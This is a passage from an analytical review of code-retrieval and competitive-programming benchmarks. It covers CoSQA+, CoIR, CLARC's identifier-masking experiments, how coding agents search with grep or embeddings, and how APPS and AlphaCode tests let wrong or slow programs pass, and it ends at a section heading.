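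1. It reads the query and the function and decides whether they clearly match, clearly don't match or are unclear.
2. For an unclear pair, it writes a test program based on one plausible reading of the query.
3. The system runs the program in an isolated environment. If the run fails, for instance because a library is missing, the model tries to repair the setup and runs it again.
4. The model gives a final verdict after seeing the test program and its output.

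One query is about how to check whether a folder exists and create it if it doesn't. The function `make_folder` is judged not to match this query because it drops the last part of the path. In the test, it should create `test_folder/sub_folder` but creates only `test_folder`. A reader could easily miss this error, since the function does check for folders and create missing ones.

Gong and colleagues checked the labels on 1,000 random pairs. Three experienced developers wrote their own tests for each pair and settled the label by majority vote or discussion. The automatic system's labels matched theirs on 93.9% of pairs, compared with 89.1% for Python experts who worked without tests and 88.3% for DeepSeek-V3 when it only read the code. The developers also agreed with each other more when they used tests (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.60 without tests). The objection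 to labelling by eye is therefore justified, although people who only read the code still labelled about nine in ten of these pairs correctly.

The tests improved accuracy only when they could run. Without the repair step, accuracy was 85.4%, lower than when the same model only read the code. Accuracy was 85.3% when the model predicted the output instead of running the program.

Most labels in CoSQA+ still come from a language model's judgement of what the code appears to do. Only 33% of pairs were unclear enough to need a test, and 84% of the test programs ran, so a completed test supports roughly 28% of the labels. The tests also can't resolve a vague query. "Slice every 5 items python" could mean taking the first five items, taking every fifth item or cutting a list into groups of five, and the system tests only one interpretation.

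Search methods score low on CoSQA+. CodeBERT came first with a MAP of 0.164, ahead of several newer general-purpose embedding models, while a bag-of-words method got 0.027. Gong and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's lead to its tuning for code search, but it was also one of the three models used to choose the candidates, which introduces the same pooling bias as in the CodeSearchNet challenge. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because the other two did worse than some models that weren't used. The pool is also narrow. When CodeBERT alone was used to pick 20 functions for each query, its choices overlapped with the joint selection by only 13.5%. Most functions that a single model would pick therefore have no label, and unlabelled functions count as wrong.

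### CoIR: ten datasets and one score

CoSQA and CoSQA+ each test one task in one language. CoIR (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combines ten datasets covering eight retrieval tasks and 14 programming languages. Some tasks use code as the query, such as finding the same program in another language, and others mix code with text, such as finding the answer to a programming question. Eight of the datasets already existed. The score is NDCG over the first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

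Li and colleagues tested nine embedding models and BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula that gives more weight to rare words. Voyage-Code-002, a commercial model trained on code, had the highest mean score at 56.3, just ahead of the general-purpose E5-Mistral at 55.2. BM25's mean was 29.8. No model was best on every dataset. The table shows the highest score any model achieved on each dataset in that first test, and the scores of SFR-Embedding-Code-2B, a Salesforce model that led CoIR's own leaderboard in early 2026.

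| Dataset | What the model has to find | BM25 | Best in first test | SFR-Embedding-Code-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | a solution to a contest problem | 1.0 | 26.5 | 75.0 |
| CoSQA | a Python function for a web query | 14.0 | 32.8 | 36.3 |
| Synthetic Text2SQL | a database query for a question | 16.9 | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| CodeSearchNet | the docstring of a function | 26.8 | 81.8 | 73.5 |
| CodeSearchNet-CCR | the second part of a function | 34.7 | 73.5 | 85.8 |
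| CodeTransOcean-Contest | the same program in another language | 50.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| CodeTransOcean-DL | the same program in another deep learning framework | 8.7 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| StackOverflow QA | the answer to a question | 56.8 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| CodeFeedback, single turn | the answer to a question | 54.3 | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| CodeFeedback, multi-turn | the next answer in a conversation | 34.7 | 42.0 | 53.1 |
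| Mean of one system | | 29.8 | 56.3 | 67.4 |

The official leaderboard seems to lag behind. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 82.3 as the highest mean. Progress has been uneven, with scores on APPS nearly tripling while those on CoSQA have risen by less than four points. If a large share of CoSQA's answers are wrong, as the audit of 80 pairs suggests, a small gain is to be expected, because a better model can't learn to predict arbitrary labels.

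Most of the models scored higher on CodeSearchNet than on CoIR as a whole, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to CodeSearchNet. This is plausible, because BM25, which has no training to overfit, scored slightly lower on CodeSearchNet than it did on average, which suggests that the dataset is not simply easier.

Several of CoIR's tasks have little to do with what code does. Xue and colleagues point out that CodeSearchNet-CCR cuts each function at an arbitrary character, sometimes in the middle of a name, and gives both parts the function's name as a title. In the multi-turn conversations, earlier answers often contain a full solution, so the model only has to find similar text. On the database task, BM25 scored 16.9 and the best embedding model 69.3 in Li and colleagues' own results. These scores contradict Xue and colleagues' claim that keyword search does well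 there because table names in the question reappear in the answer.

### Old functions and missing answers

CoSQA, CoSQA+ and three of CoIR's ten datasets reuse functions from CodeSearchNet, so they inherit its contamination problem. New queries make this less serious, because a model's training data may contain a function and its docstring many times without containing the Bing query that the function answers.

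CoIR also goes back to one correct answer per query, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. With only one correct answer, NDCG depends entirely on that answer's rank and measures much the same thing as MRR. *Hidden Positives*, a 2026 conference paper, estimates how many good answers such labels miss. In six widely used code retrieval benchmarks, between 44% and 87% of the results that a strong language model judged relevant were not labelled as relevant. The model only read the code, so some of those results may not work, but only a very high error rate would eliminate the problem. Low scores on these benchmarks can therefore understate how good a model is.

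Models with high scores can still fail to tell working code from broken code. *CoQuIR* (2026) tested 23 search systems on 42,725 queries with code-quality annotations, and even the best systems often failed to distinguish buggy or insecure functions from sound ones. CoSQA+ includes some near misses, such as `make_folder`, but only by accident, whereas Xue and colleagues include them on purpose in their own benchmark, CoREB. They had language models solve rewritten contest problems, ran every solution, and kept the failed ones in the pool as wrong answers. The best embedding model scored an NDCG of 0.44 (out of 1) at finding a working program from a description. With short keyword queries, every model scored close to zero, though a few keywords may not be enough to identify one contest problem among many.

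### How coding agents search

A growing share of code search is done by coding agents, which are language models that work on a software project in a loop, searching, reading files, editing and running commands. Many agents don't use embeddings. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 agents and found that eight, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, search with tools such as grep, a command that lists the lines containing a given string. Only one let the model call an embedding search as a tool. Embeddings are still common in code editors. Cursor uses an index of them, and GitHub says its new embedding model for Copilot, its coding assistant, improved retrieval quality by 37.6%.

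A strong model can search code very well with grep. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), Codex with grep put the right file first in 91.2% of tasks. This seems to conflict with CoIR, where embeddings beat keyword search by a wide margin. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the difference. They collected 1,265 descriptions of real changes to ten Python projects and had search systems rank each project's files. The correct files were the source files that the developers had edited for each change.

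Benchmarks often put keyword search at a disadvantage, which partly explains embedding models' lead over it. Embedding models work best on short pieces of code, and researchers tend to give BM25 the same pieces, although it does better on whole files. On queries taken from curated issue reports, the embedding model led by 0.121 NDCG when BM25 searched pieces of 1,000 characters, but by only 0.034 when it searched whole files. On the original text of developers' change requests, a lead of 0.059 to 0.125 remained. Xue, Zhang and colleagues chose BM25's settings on the same queries they tested it on, so the real lead may be somewhat larger.

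The other part is vocabulary. They had a language model read each description and guess which function names, file names and error messages the relevant code might contain, then added these guesses to the query. On the curated queries, BM25 rose from 0.498 to 0.613, above the embedding model's 0.532. It also moved slightly ahead on the other three query sets, but by margins small enough to be chance. The embedding model gained much less from the same guesses. An agent with grep does something similar when it thinks of a likely name and searches for it. The language model that writes the query then supplies the connection between "read JSON data" and `deserialize`, and the search tool only has to match strings.

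Xue, Zhang and colleagues gave one agent different search tools on 96 tasks, and the share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points. When they changed the language model and its setup on 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30%. *RepoNav* (2026) also kept the embedding index fixed and improved an agent's results by changing how the agent organised and navigated the search results.

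There is also evidence for embeddings. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on questions about whole Python projects. Agents with an embedding index answered 65.2% correctly. Agents that passed the search to a sub-agent with grep-like tools answered 46.2% correctly, at more than twice the cost per correct answer. But 41.8% of the second group's failures happened when the main agent and the sub-agent handed work to each other, so the lower score may be due more to delegation than to grep.

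An embedding benchmark's score for one ranked list is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will find code. An agent can rephrase a query, open ten results and reject nine. The best system in Kapoor and Khan's test always had the working function in its top ten but usually ranked a faulty copy first. It could still serve such an agent well if the agent's language model can detect the fault. A model that does well on one kind of search may also do poorly on another. In *CORE-Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark designed with agents in mind, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 72.7 on the first of three levels and 18.3 on the second, where it had to find the places in a project that needed editing.

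## CLARC and code search with the names removed

Husain and colleagues suspected in 2019 that code search relied mainly on the names of functions and variables. To test this directly, researchers replace each name with a placeholder, delete the comments and docstrings, and run the same queries again. The program still does the same thing, so a model that recognised functions by their logic should rank them much as before.

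An early version of this experiment is AdvTest, which Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, built from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. Here is one of its functions, with the original on the left and the masked version on the right:

```
def matchall(text, patterns):             def func(arg0, arg1):
    ret = []                                  arg2 = []
    for pattern in patterns:                  for arg3 in arg1:
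        match = re.findall(pattern, text)         arg4 = re.findall(arg3, arg0)
        ret += match                              arg2 += arg4
    return ret                                return arg2
```

The query is "Scans through a string for substrings matched some patterns." The names in the original code repeat the words "match" and "pattern", and the masked version contains neither. It keeps `re.findall`, because renaming a function from Python's standard library would break the program. "Find all" is a good hint for this query, so *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), which still uses AdvTest, overstates the case when it describes AdvTest as forcing models to rely on semantics.

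With the names masked, CodeBERT's MRR on Python fell from 0.869 to 0.507. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained only on ordinary text, fell from 0.809 to 0.419. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar names, because AdvTest masks names only in its validation and test functions, so a model trained on its data is not given names like `arg3` until it is scored.

### Which cues matter

*SACL* (Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie, 2025) removed the cues in stages, in searches for solutions to the problems in HumanEval and in MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks. The table gives the share of queries for which GIST-large, a general text-embedding model, ranked the correct function first (Recall@1).

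| What was masked | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 100% |
| Docstrings and comments | 62.4% | 98.8% |
| Docstrings, comments and function names | 22.0% | 54.3% |
| Docstrings, comments, function and variable names | 9.0% | 18.9% |

Deleting the docstrings made almost no difference on HumanEval because its queries include the first line of the function, which contains the function's exact name. Part of the later drop on HumanEval therefore comes from losing a literal match that real queries seldom offer.

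In these runs Gupta and colleagues masked every function in the search pool, then masked only the correct function and left the others as their programmers had written them. On HumanEval, the correct function's average rank worsened from 87 to 288 for one model and from 26 to 97 for a small OpenAI embedding model. (The pool was evidently larger than HumanEval's own 164 functions.) Both models were therefore ranking many wrong functions above the correct one because the wrong ones had readable names and documentation. The second setup is closer to practice, where well and badly documented code are mixed together.

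Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from training pairs such as CodeSearchNet's docstrings and functions, which share many words. Their count of shared words in MBPP after masking fits this explanation. On average, the wrong function that shared the most words with the query shared more than the right function did.

### How CLARC works

GIST-large was not designed for code, and MBPP's tasks are programming exercises. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on C and C++ functions from 45 popular GitHub projects. It includes only functions that compile. Two language models, o3-mini and Grok 4, described each one without using its function or variable names. To check the descriptions, three doctoral students compared a sample with descriptions by experienced engineers, without knowing which were which, and rated the machine-written ones at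 least as highly.

CLARC has 1,245 query-code pairs. The function uses only the standard library in 526 pairs, also uses project-defined data types in 469, and calls helper functions from the project in 250. Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of the code. The first replaces names with neutral ones such as `func_a` and `var_b`, and the second replaces them with random strings. For the other two, they compiled the functions to assembly, which lists a processor's individual instructions, and to WebAssembly, a similar low-level format for web browsers.

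The table shows NDCG, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the original names and with random ones. For the last group, the code includes the helper functions.

| Model | Standard library only: original | Random | Custom types: original | Random | Helpers: original | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 89.0 | 83.9 | 94.1 | 75.2 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| OASIS | 89.1 | 82.3 | 91.1 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 34.7 |
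| Nomic-emb-code | 88.6 | 77.1 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 69.5 | 30.3 |
| OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 83.6 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 32.5 | 83.8 | 33.3 |
| CodeT5+ | 64.5 | 35.0 | 53.0 | 14.4 | 21.1 | 7.1 |

The losses varied widely. Voyage-code-3, a commercial model trained for code search, lost 5 points on self-contained functions, while OpenAI's general-purpose model lost 53 on functions with custom types. Neutral names lowered scores less than random ones in most cases. With neutral names, Voyage, OASIS and Nomic each lost no more than 2 points on self-contained functions.

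Scores on assembly were far lower. Wang and colleagues tested only the Voyage and OpenAI models on it, and these scored 34.1 and 11.5 on self-contained functions.

### Do the models ignore what the code does?

Wang and colleagues conclude that current search models depend heavily on identifiers rather than on the semantics of the code. Their own figures for self-contained functions are hard to reconcile with this. With random names, Voyage still ranked the right function first for 73% of queries. Shared words don't explain the scores on the original code either, since BM25, the keyword-ranking formula, scored only 10 to 19 there.

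Masking leaves other surface cues in the code. For example, CLARC's self-contained function `IsDigit` checks whether a character lies between '0' and '9'. Its query mentions both of those characters, the input type `char` and the output type `bool`, and all four remain in the code after renaming. Queries for self-contained functions are also long, averaging 88 tokens against 119 for the functions themselves, so they often describe the code almost step by step. The result therefore doesn't show that Voyage could find a masked function from a five-word web search.

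The larger losses in the other two groups have a different problem, which is that renaming removes information a reader would need. One query describes a function that takes a structure called `OptAnc`, containing two integers named "left" and "right", and checks whether a certain bit is set in either. The query names the structure because the language models had been told to state the types. None of these names appear in the renamed code. A perfect reader of C could still look for the bit test, but could not use the names, which are the most distinctive part of the query.

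The loss can be more serious for functions that call helpers. If a function calls `func_b`, which is defined somewhere else, a reader can't tell from the function's text what it does. CLARC includes a version of this group in which helpers are separate search results. In that version, Voyage's MRR fell from 80.5 to 31.4 with neutral names. With the helpers' code attached, it fell only from 85.4 to 58.6. The second search pool is also smaller, but the difference suggests that Voyage makes some use of the helpers' logic when their code is included.

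Neither reading explains why Voyage did slightly better on functions with helpers when the names were random than when they were neutral (66.4 against 63.9), although a random string gives less information than `func_a`. Perhaps neutral names make functions look more alike, because the same few placeholders appear in all of them.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far each function's embedding moved after renaming. It moved further when names made up more of the text, while the length and complexity of the code mattered little. They take this as support for their conclusion. The result shows that names influence the embeddings, but doesn't rule out that logic does too.

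The assembly results are weak evidence of how much search models rely on names. Compiling a self-contained function removes its names, but it also makes the code about six times as long and puts it in a language that few search models have been trained for.

CLARC supports a narrower conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. The newer code-trained models can match a detailed description to a short, self-contained function without its names. Removing the names makes general-purpose and older models perform much worse even on these functions, and it makes all the models perform much worse when the names were the only link to something defined elsewhere.

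### Training on masked code

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by training. They fine-tuned OASIS and CodeT5+, a small model from 2023, on 5,472 further pairs, in versions with original, neutral and random names. They report that a performance gap between original and masked code remained whatever training data they used.

CodeT5+ is a near-exception to this general pattern. Before fine-tuning, its MRR on self-contained functions was 58.8 with the original names and 40.2 with neutral names. After training on neutral names, it scored 74.5 and 72.7, which narrowed the gap from 19 points to 2. The gap was still 22 points on functions with custom types, as one would expect if the text lacks some of the necessary information. OASIS, which was already well adapted to C and C++, mostly got worse with fine-tuning. Training on random names lowered its scores in every group, even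 on code with random names.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, found a similar drop in scores on a different task. The model was given a program and had to find others that solve the same problem. They edited the test programs in six ways, including giving variables random names, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and swapping the two branches of an `if`. CodeBERT's score, a form of mean average precision, fell from 77.3 to 51.2 on Java and from 56.2 to 25.6 on C++. CodeSage, a model about ten times as large, fell from 72.4 to 25.9 on Java.

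These losses are harder to excuse than those on CLARC, because the query was a complete program and still contained everything needed to work out what it did. However, He et al. applied all six edits together, so the share of the loss due to names is unknown. They then trained four models, including CodeBERT, further on pairs of original and edited programs. This recovered a median of 29.6% of the loss, even though the test used the same kinds of edit as the training.

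### When the query is code

Other results for code-to-code search are more favourable. *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) compares 17 models on four datasets. One dataset contains copies of Java functions that differ only in layout, names and literal values, and every model got 98% precision on them. Changing the names hardly matters when the query and the answer are otherwise the same text.

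Separate solutions to the same problem are a harder test. Venuta and colleagues had a language model tidy up such programs and add comments, then removed the comments, the names or both. Code Llama, which is weak at this task, improved from 20% to 48% on Java when both the queries and the search pool had been tidied. The strongest models' scores changed much less, and Venuta and colleagues call these models robust to differences in style, comments and names. However, CodeXEmbed, one of the strong models, scored 87% on the original Java code, and removing the comments was associated with a fall from 87% to 72%.

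Ignoring wording may also make code search less accurate. One test used Java functions that someone had copied and then edited by adding or deleting statements. Only 29% to 42% of the strongest models' first 50 results were real matches, compared with up to 70% for the older and much weaker CodeT5. Venuta and colleagues suggest that the strong models discard the small textual similarities that would identify such copies.

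Embeddings can still work much better than keywords when names are unhelpful. Tosoni (2026), in *MediaWiki Code2Code Search*, built a search engine for the software behind Wikipedia. On queries containing familiar algorithms written with unusual names, its embedding model scored an NDCG of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for BM25. On code specific to Wikipedia's own software, BM25 was slightly ahead (0.69 to 0.64). There were only 27 queries, and three AI models graded the results, so the result is useful mainly as a counterexample.

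Names can also be poor evidence of what code does. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of query on a collection of 117,950 pieces of code from scientific projects. The best model had an MRR of 0.76 when the query was a function's docstring, and 0.18 when it was only the function's name, such as `calc_snr` for a signal-to-noise ratio. The gap shows that a terse name may give a search model little information. It doesn't measure how much models rely on names, because nothing was renamed and a name is a much shorter query than a docstring.

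### Describing the code first

To counter the bias towards names, Gupta and colleagues used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to describe each function in under 100 words. Their search system compares the query with both the code and the description, and gives the description 70% of the weight.

In one example, the query asks for the numbers from 0 to n as a string with spaces between them. The correct function had been reduced to a single line with the names `func_0` and `var_0`, and its similarity to the query was 0.49. A function that checks whether a sequence is linear ranked higher, at 0.54. Llama described the correct function as producing a string of space-separated integers. This description raised the correct function's combined score to 0.65, while the other function got 0.55. The correct function moved from 18th place to first.

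With everything masked, the descriptions raised Recall@1 from 9.0% to 18.4% on MBPP and from 18.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval, recovering roughly a tenth of the loss on MBPP and a sixth on HumanEval. Llama had no names to use either, so it must have inferred the purpose of many functions from their logic, which GIST-large had failed to do with the same text. This suggests that even a small generative model is better than the retriever at inferring what code does.

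There are two reasons for caution. Solutions to HumanEval problems had been public for years, and Llama may have recognised some of them. Masking also considerably reduced GPT-4o's accuracy when Gupta and colleagues asked it to pick the best match from a set containing the correct function and up to 50 others.

Generating models also seem to rely on names more for some kinds of code than for others. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise code before and after renaming, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. For solutions to programming contests, no model's score fell by more than 6 points out of 100. For whole classes, which group related data and functions, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o identified one class as a game of Minesweeper when the names were present, but without them it described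 the grid updates line by line and did not mention a game.

### Are names fair evidence?

The Minesweeper summary was partly right, since the program does update a grid. Le and colleagues argue that code communicates through two channels, its formal behaviour and the names that tell people what it is for. Names can contain facts that the behaviour does not. A function that multiplies two numbers could compute the area of a room or the price of an order, and a reader can tell which only from the names. Programmers choose names to help other people read their code, and people searching for code read them too, so a search engine that ignored names would lose useful evidence.

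So a fall in score after masking is not a fault in itself. A fair standard would be how well programmers find the same masked functions, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues measured this. A model that relies on names may be what a user needs for ordinary, well-named code, but its score can't be counted as evidence of semantic understanding.

Reliance on names becomes a practical problem when the names are missing or misleading. Compiled programs and obfuscated code lack the original names, and language models may be able to restore them. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tests this on obfuscated Java. Misleading names are worse than missing ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which shuffled or misleading names hurt models of CodeBERT's type more than random strings did. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6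 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code.

A name can also describe what the programmer intended but not what the code does, as in the faulty copies that Kapoor and Khan added to their search pool. Gemini Embedding 2 scored at least one of these copies above the working function for 66.8% of queries, compared with the 80% expected from random scores. It ranked three faulty copies of `lowest_set_bit` above the correct one, and the name could not help distinguish them because all the copies shared it.

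## APPS and CodeContests, the first competition-level benchmarks

APPS (2021) and CodeContests (2022) are benchmarks made from programming contests. A model has to write each program from scratch, so there is no existing function whose name could give the answer away. The main doubt about its score is whether the programs that pass the tests are correct. These two benchmarks are useful for examining that doubt because researchers have measured how often wrong programs pass their tests and, for CodeContests, how often correct programs fail them.

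In a typical contest, entrants have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem has a statement of several paragraphs, often including a story that has nothing to do with the solution. The statement describes the input and output, sets limits on input size, running time and memory, and gives a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. Entrants send complete programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests. Failed submissions incur penalties.

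*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a medium-difficulty problem called "Backspace" as its example. The program receives two strings, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if this can produce t and NO if it can't. Pressing backspace instead of the first and fourth letters of "ababa" produces "ba", but no choice of backspaces produces "bb".

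The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program must finish in two seconds, so it can't try every combination of key presses. An efficient program works backwards from the ends of the two strings. If the current letters match, it moves back one letter in both. If they don't, it skips two letters of s, because a backspace removes both the letter it replaces and the one before it.

Contest problems seemed a good test of reasoning because entrants have to work out an algorithm that the problem statement doesn't mention. HumanEval's docstrings tend to say fairly directly what to implement. Contest problems are also longer. Li and colleagues give a median description of 1,628 characters, against 396 for HumanEval, and a median solution of 606 characters, against 148.5. Organisers write new problems for each contest, so entrants can't simply look up the answers.

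### APPS and its first results

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis and Codewars, with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half has 1,000 introductory problems (such as counting the vowels in a string), 3,000 at the level of a job interview and 1,000 at the level of advanced school and university competitions.

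APPS has two scores. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The test case average is the mean share of tests passed, so a program that passes 15 of 20 tests contributes 0.75. Hendrycks and colleagues added this more lenient score because strict accuracy was so low that it might have hidden progress. But the test case average is a poor guide to whether a program is correct. If every answer to a problem is YES or NO, a program that always prints NO could pass half the tests. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a higher test case average on interview problems than on introductory ones (9.1% against 7.4%), although it fully solved fewer of the interview problems.

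The best model in the first test was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its strict accuracy was 3.9% on introductory problems, 0.6% on interview problems and zero on competition problems. GPT-3, which was far larger but had not been trained on APPS, solved 3 of the 5,000 problems. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems were not valid Python.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought it implausible that memorisation explained all of the models' performance, because they expected a model that only memorised solutions to do equally well at every level of difficulty. This argument is weak, because solutions to easy problems are shorter and probably appear on more web pages, so they should also be easier to memorise.

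Scores on APPS rose quickly. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one attempt and 25% with a thousand. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems using CodeChain, a method in which the model revises its own programs. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) includes these GPT-4 results.

Codex solved 22.8% of the introductory APPS problems when the researchers generated a thousand programs per problem, discarded those that failed the sample tests in the problem statement, and submitted one of the rest. The sample tests alone were enough to find a passing program for nearly every problem where Codex had generated one.

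### How AlphaCode worked

AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind, applied this idea on a much larger scale. Li and colleagues trained its models on 715 GB of code from GitHub and then on CodeContests, a dataset they built for the purpose, with 13,328 training problems, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. All the training data had appeared online before any of the validation problems, and all the validation problems before any of the test problems. For a new problem, AlphaCode proceeded as follows:

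1. It generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them varied, each request included a random difficulty rating and random topic labels, such as "greedy" or "number theory".
2. It ran every program on the sample tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99%. Thousands could still remain.
3. A second model, trained to write test inputs, produced new inputs for the problem. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on them and grouped together those that gave the same outputs.
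4. It submitted one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, up to a limit of ten.

The third step works without knowing the right outputs. It relies on correct programs all behaving alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways, so a large group is more likely to be correct. Grouping also prevents the system from using several of its ten submissions on programs that do the same thing.

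With a million programs per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems. With a thousand, it solved 21.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode on ten past Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, which put it slightly below the middle. This share ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. Because contests penalise slow answers, the average depends on an estimate of how fast AlphaCode would have submitted its own, and it rises to 77.2% under the most pessimistic assumption. Even so, no earlier system had come close to this level. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) reports that the founder of Codeforces compared AlphaCode to a "promising new competitor".

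### Does a search through a million programs show understanding?

Fewer than 1% of the programs from AlphaCode's largest model passed even the sample tests. The system ran the programs and used their output to filter and group them, so it could choose among them without a semantic understanding of the code.

One problem shows how unreliable the underlying model was. Given a prime number P, the program has to find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. The numbers 2 and P − 1 always work, since both leave 1. When Li and colleagues gave the model the label "number theory" as a hint, 29 of 2,048 programs (1.4%) were correct, compared with 9 when the label was "brute force". A person who had noticed the trick would succeed far more often.

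On the other hand, blind search could never have found these programs. The number of possible programs of even a few lines is so large that a million random attempts would achieve nothing, so the model must have used the statement to narrow the search. Li and colleagues tested this with a smaller, one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode. They reworded some statements and measured how often the resulting programs solved the original problem:

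| Statement given to the model | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% |
| Same problem, wordier | 19.4% |
| Same problem, algorithm described only in words | 19.7% |
| Related problem | 3.2% |
| Opposite problem | 0.1% |
| Important details missing | 0.03% |

A model that recognised only the topic would have done about as well on the opposite problem as on the original. In a separate test, replacing seven words with synonyms lowered the share of problems solved only slightly, from 13.5% to 12.5%.

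AlphaCode also did not copy its solutions from its training data. Li and colleagues compared correct programs by AlphaCode and by humans with that data, looking for the longest stretches of shared text. These were about as long for AlphaCode's programs as for the human ones, and they mostly contained routine code for reading the input.

These experiments are good evidence that the model followed the problem statement, but much weaker evidence that it could tell whether its own programs worked. Human entrants also run their programs on the samples and throw away drafts that fail, but they usually learn something from the failure and don't need hundreds of thousands of drafts.

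### Wrong programs that pass

Mass sampling also makes weak tests a much bigger problem. If one wrong program in a thousand passes the tests, a single wrong attempt will almost certainly fail, but about ten of 10,000 wrong attempts will pass.

Here is a wrong program for "Backspace":

```python
for _ in range(int(input())):
    s = input()
    t = input()
    print("YES" if s.endswith(t) else "NO")
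```

The program only checks whether s ends with t. The problem's four samples are "ababa" and "ba" (YES), "ababa" and "bb" (NO), "aaa" and "aaaa" (NO), and "aababa" and "ababa" (YES). The program gets all four right, and it is also right whenever it prints YES, because if s ends with t one can press backspace for all the earlier letters and then type t. But for "abc" and "a" it prints NO, although the correct answer is YES, since one can type "a" and "b" and then press backspace instead of "c". Adding long random strings of similar length would not expose the error, because the correct answer for them is almost always NO. The tests need a case in which backspace deletes a letter that comes after the remaining text.

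Hendrycks and colleagues knew that APPS had this weakness. They read every GPT-Neo program that had passed a problem with only two or three tests. With two tests, 8 of the 12 programs were wrong, and with three tests, 1 of 6. They nevertheless reported false-positive rates below 1%, because they divided the 8 wrong programs by all 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. That definition is legitimate, but the rates are low mostly because GPT-Neo rarely passed anything. To judge whether a passing program is correct, a reader needs the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was two thirds for problems with two tests. By their counts, problems with two or three tests make up about a third of the APPS test set.

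Li and colleagues measured the rate in this second sense. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that the small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs generated per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
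| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

To cut the false positive rate in CodeContests from 62% to 4%, "Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" made new test inputs by randomly changing existing ones, for instance by adding one to a number or swapping two letters. It kept an input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output for it. It also dropped validation and test problems that still had fewer than five tests besides the samples, or whose tests all had the same answer.

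The 4% is 2 programs out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The figures for the other datasets also apply only to a weak model with many attempts, and a stronger model with one attempt will have fewer false positives. But the comparison within CodeContests is fair, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The added tests were much less effective at catching slow programs than incorrect ones. Correct but slow programs rose from 26% to 42% of passing programs, because most of the incorrect ones no longer passed. The tests probably missed slow programs because Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so Li and colleagues lacked the large inputs that expose them. Small random changes to short inputs don't produce large ones.

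Hendrycks and colleagues unintentionally give an example of a slow program, written by GPT-2, that passes all 18 tests for a problem asking how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. The program converts every substring to a number and checks whether it is even. A string of 10,000 digits has about 50 million substrings, most of them thousands of digits long. Looking at each digit once would be enough, because a number is even exactly when its last digit is. The 18 tests must have contained only short strings or allowed a great deal of time.

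Whether a slow program should count as correct depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Such a program gives the right output for every input, so the model got the program's meaning right in the input-output sense. But finding an efficient method is most of the difficulty in a contest. If the 46% rate also applied to AlphaCode's best validation score of 34.2%, a contest would have accepted solutions to only about 18% of the validation problems. The ranking against human entrants avoids this issue because Codeforces judged those programs with its own full tests.

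### Correct programs that fail

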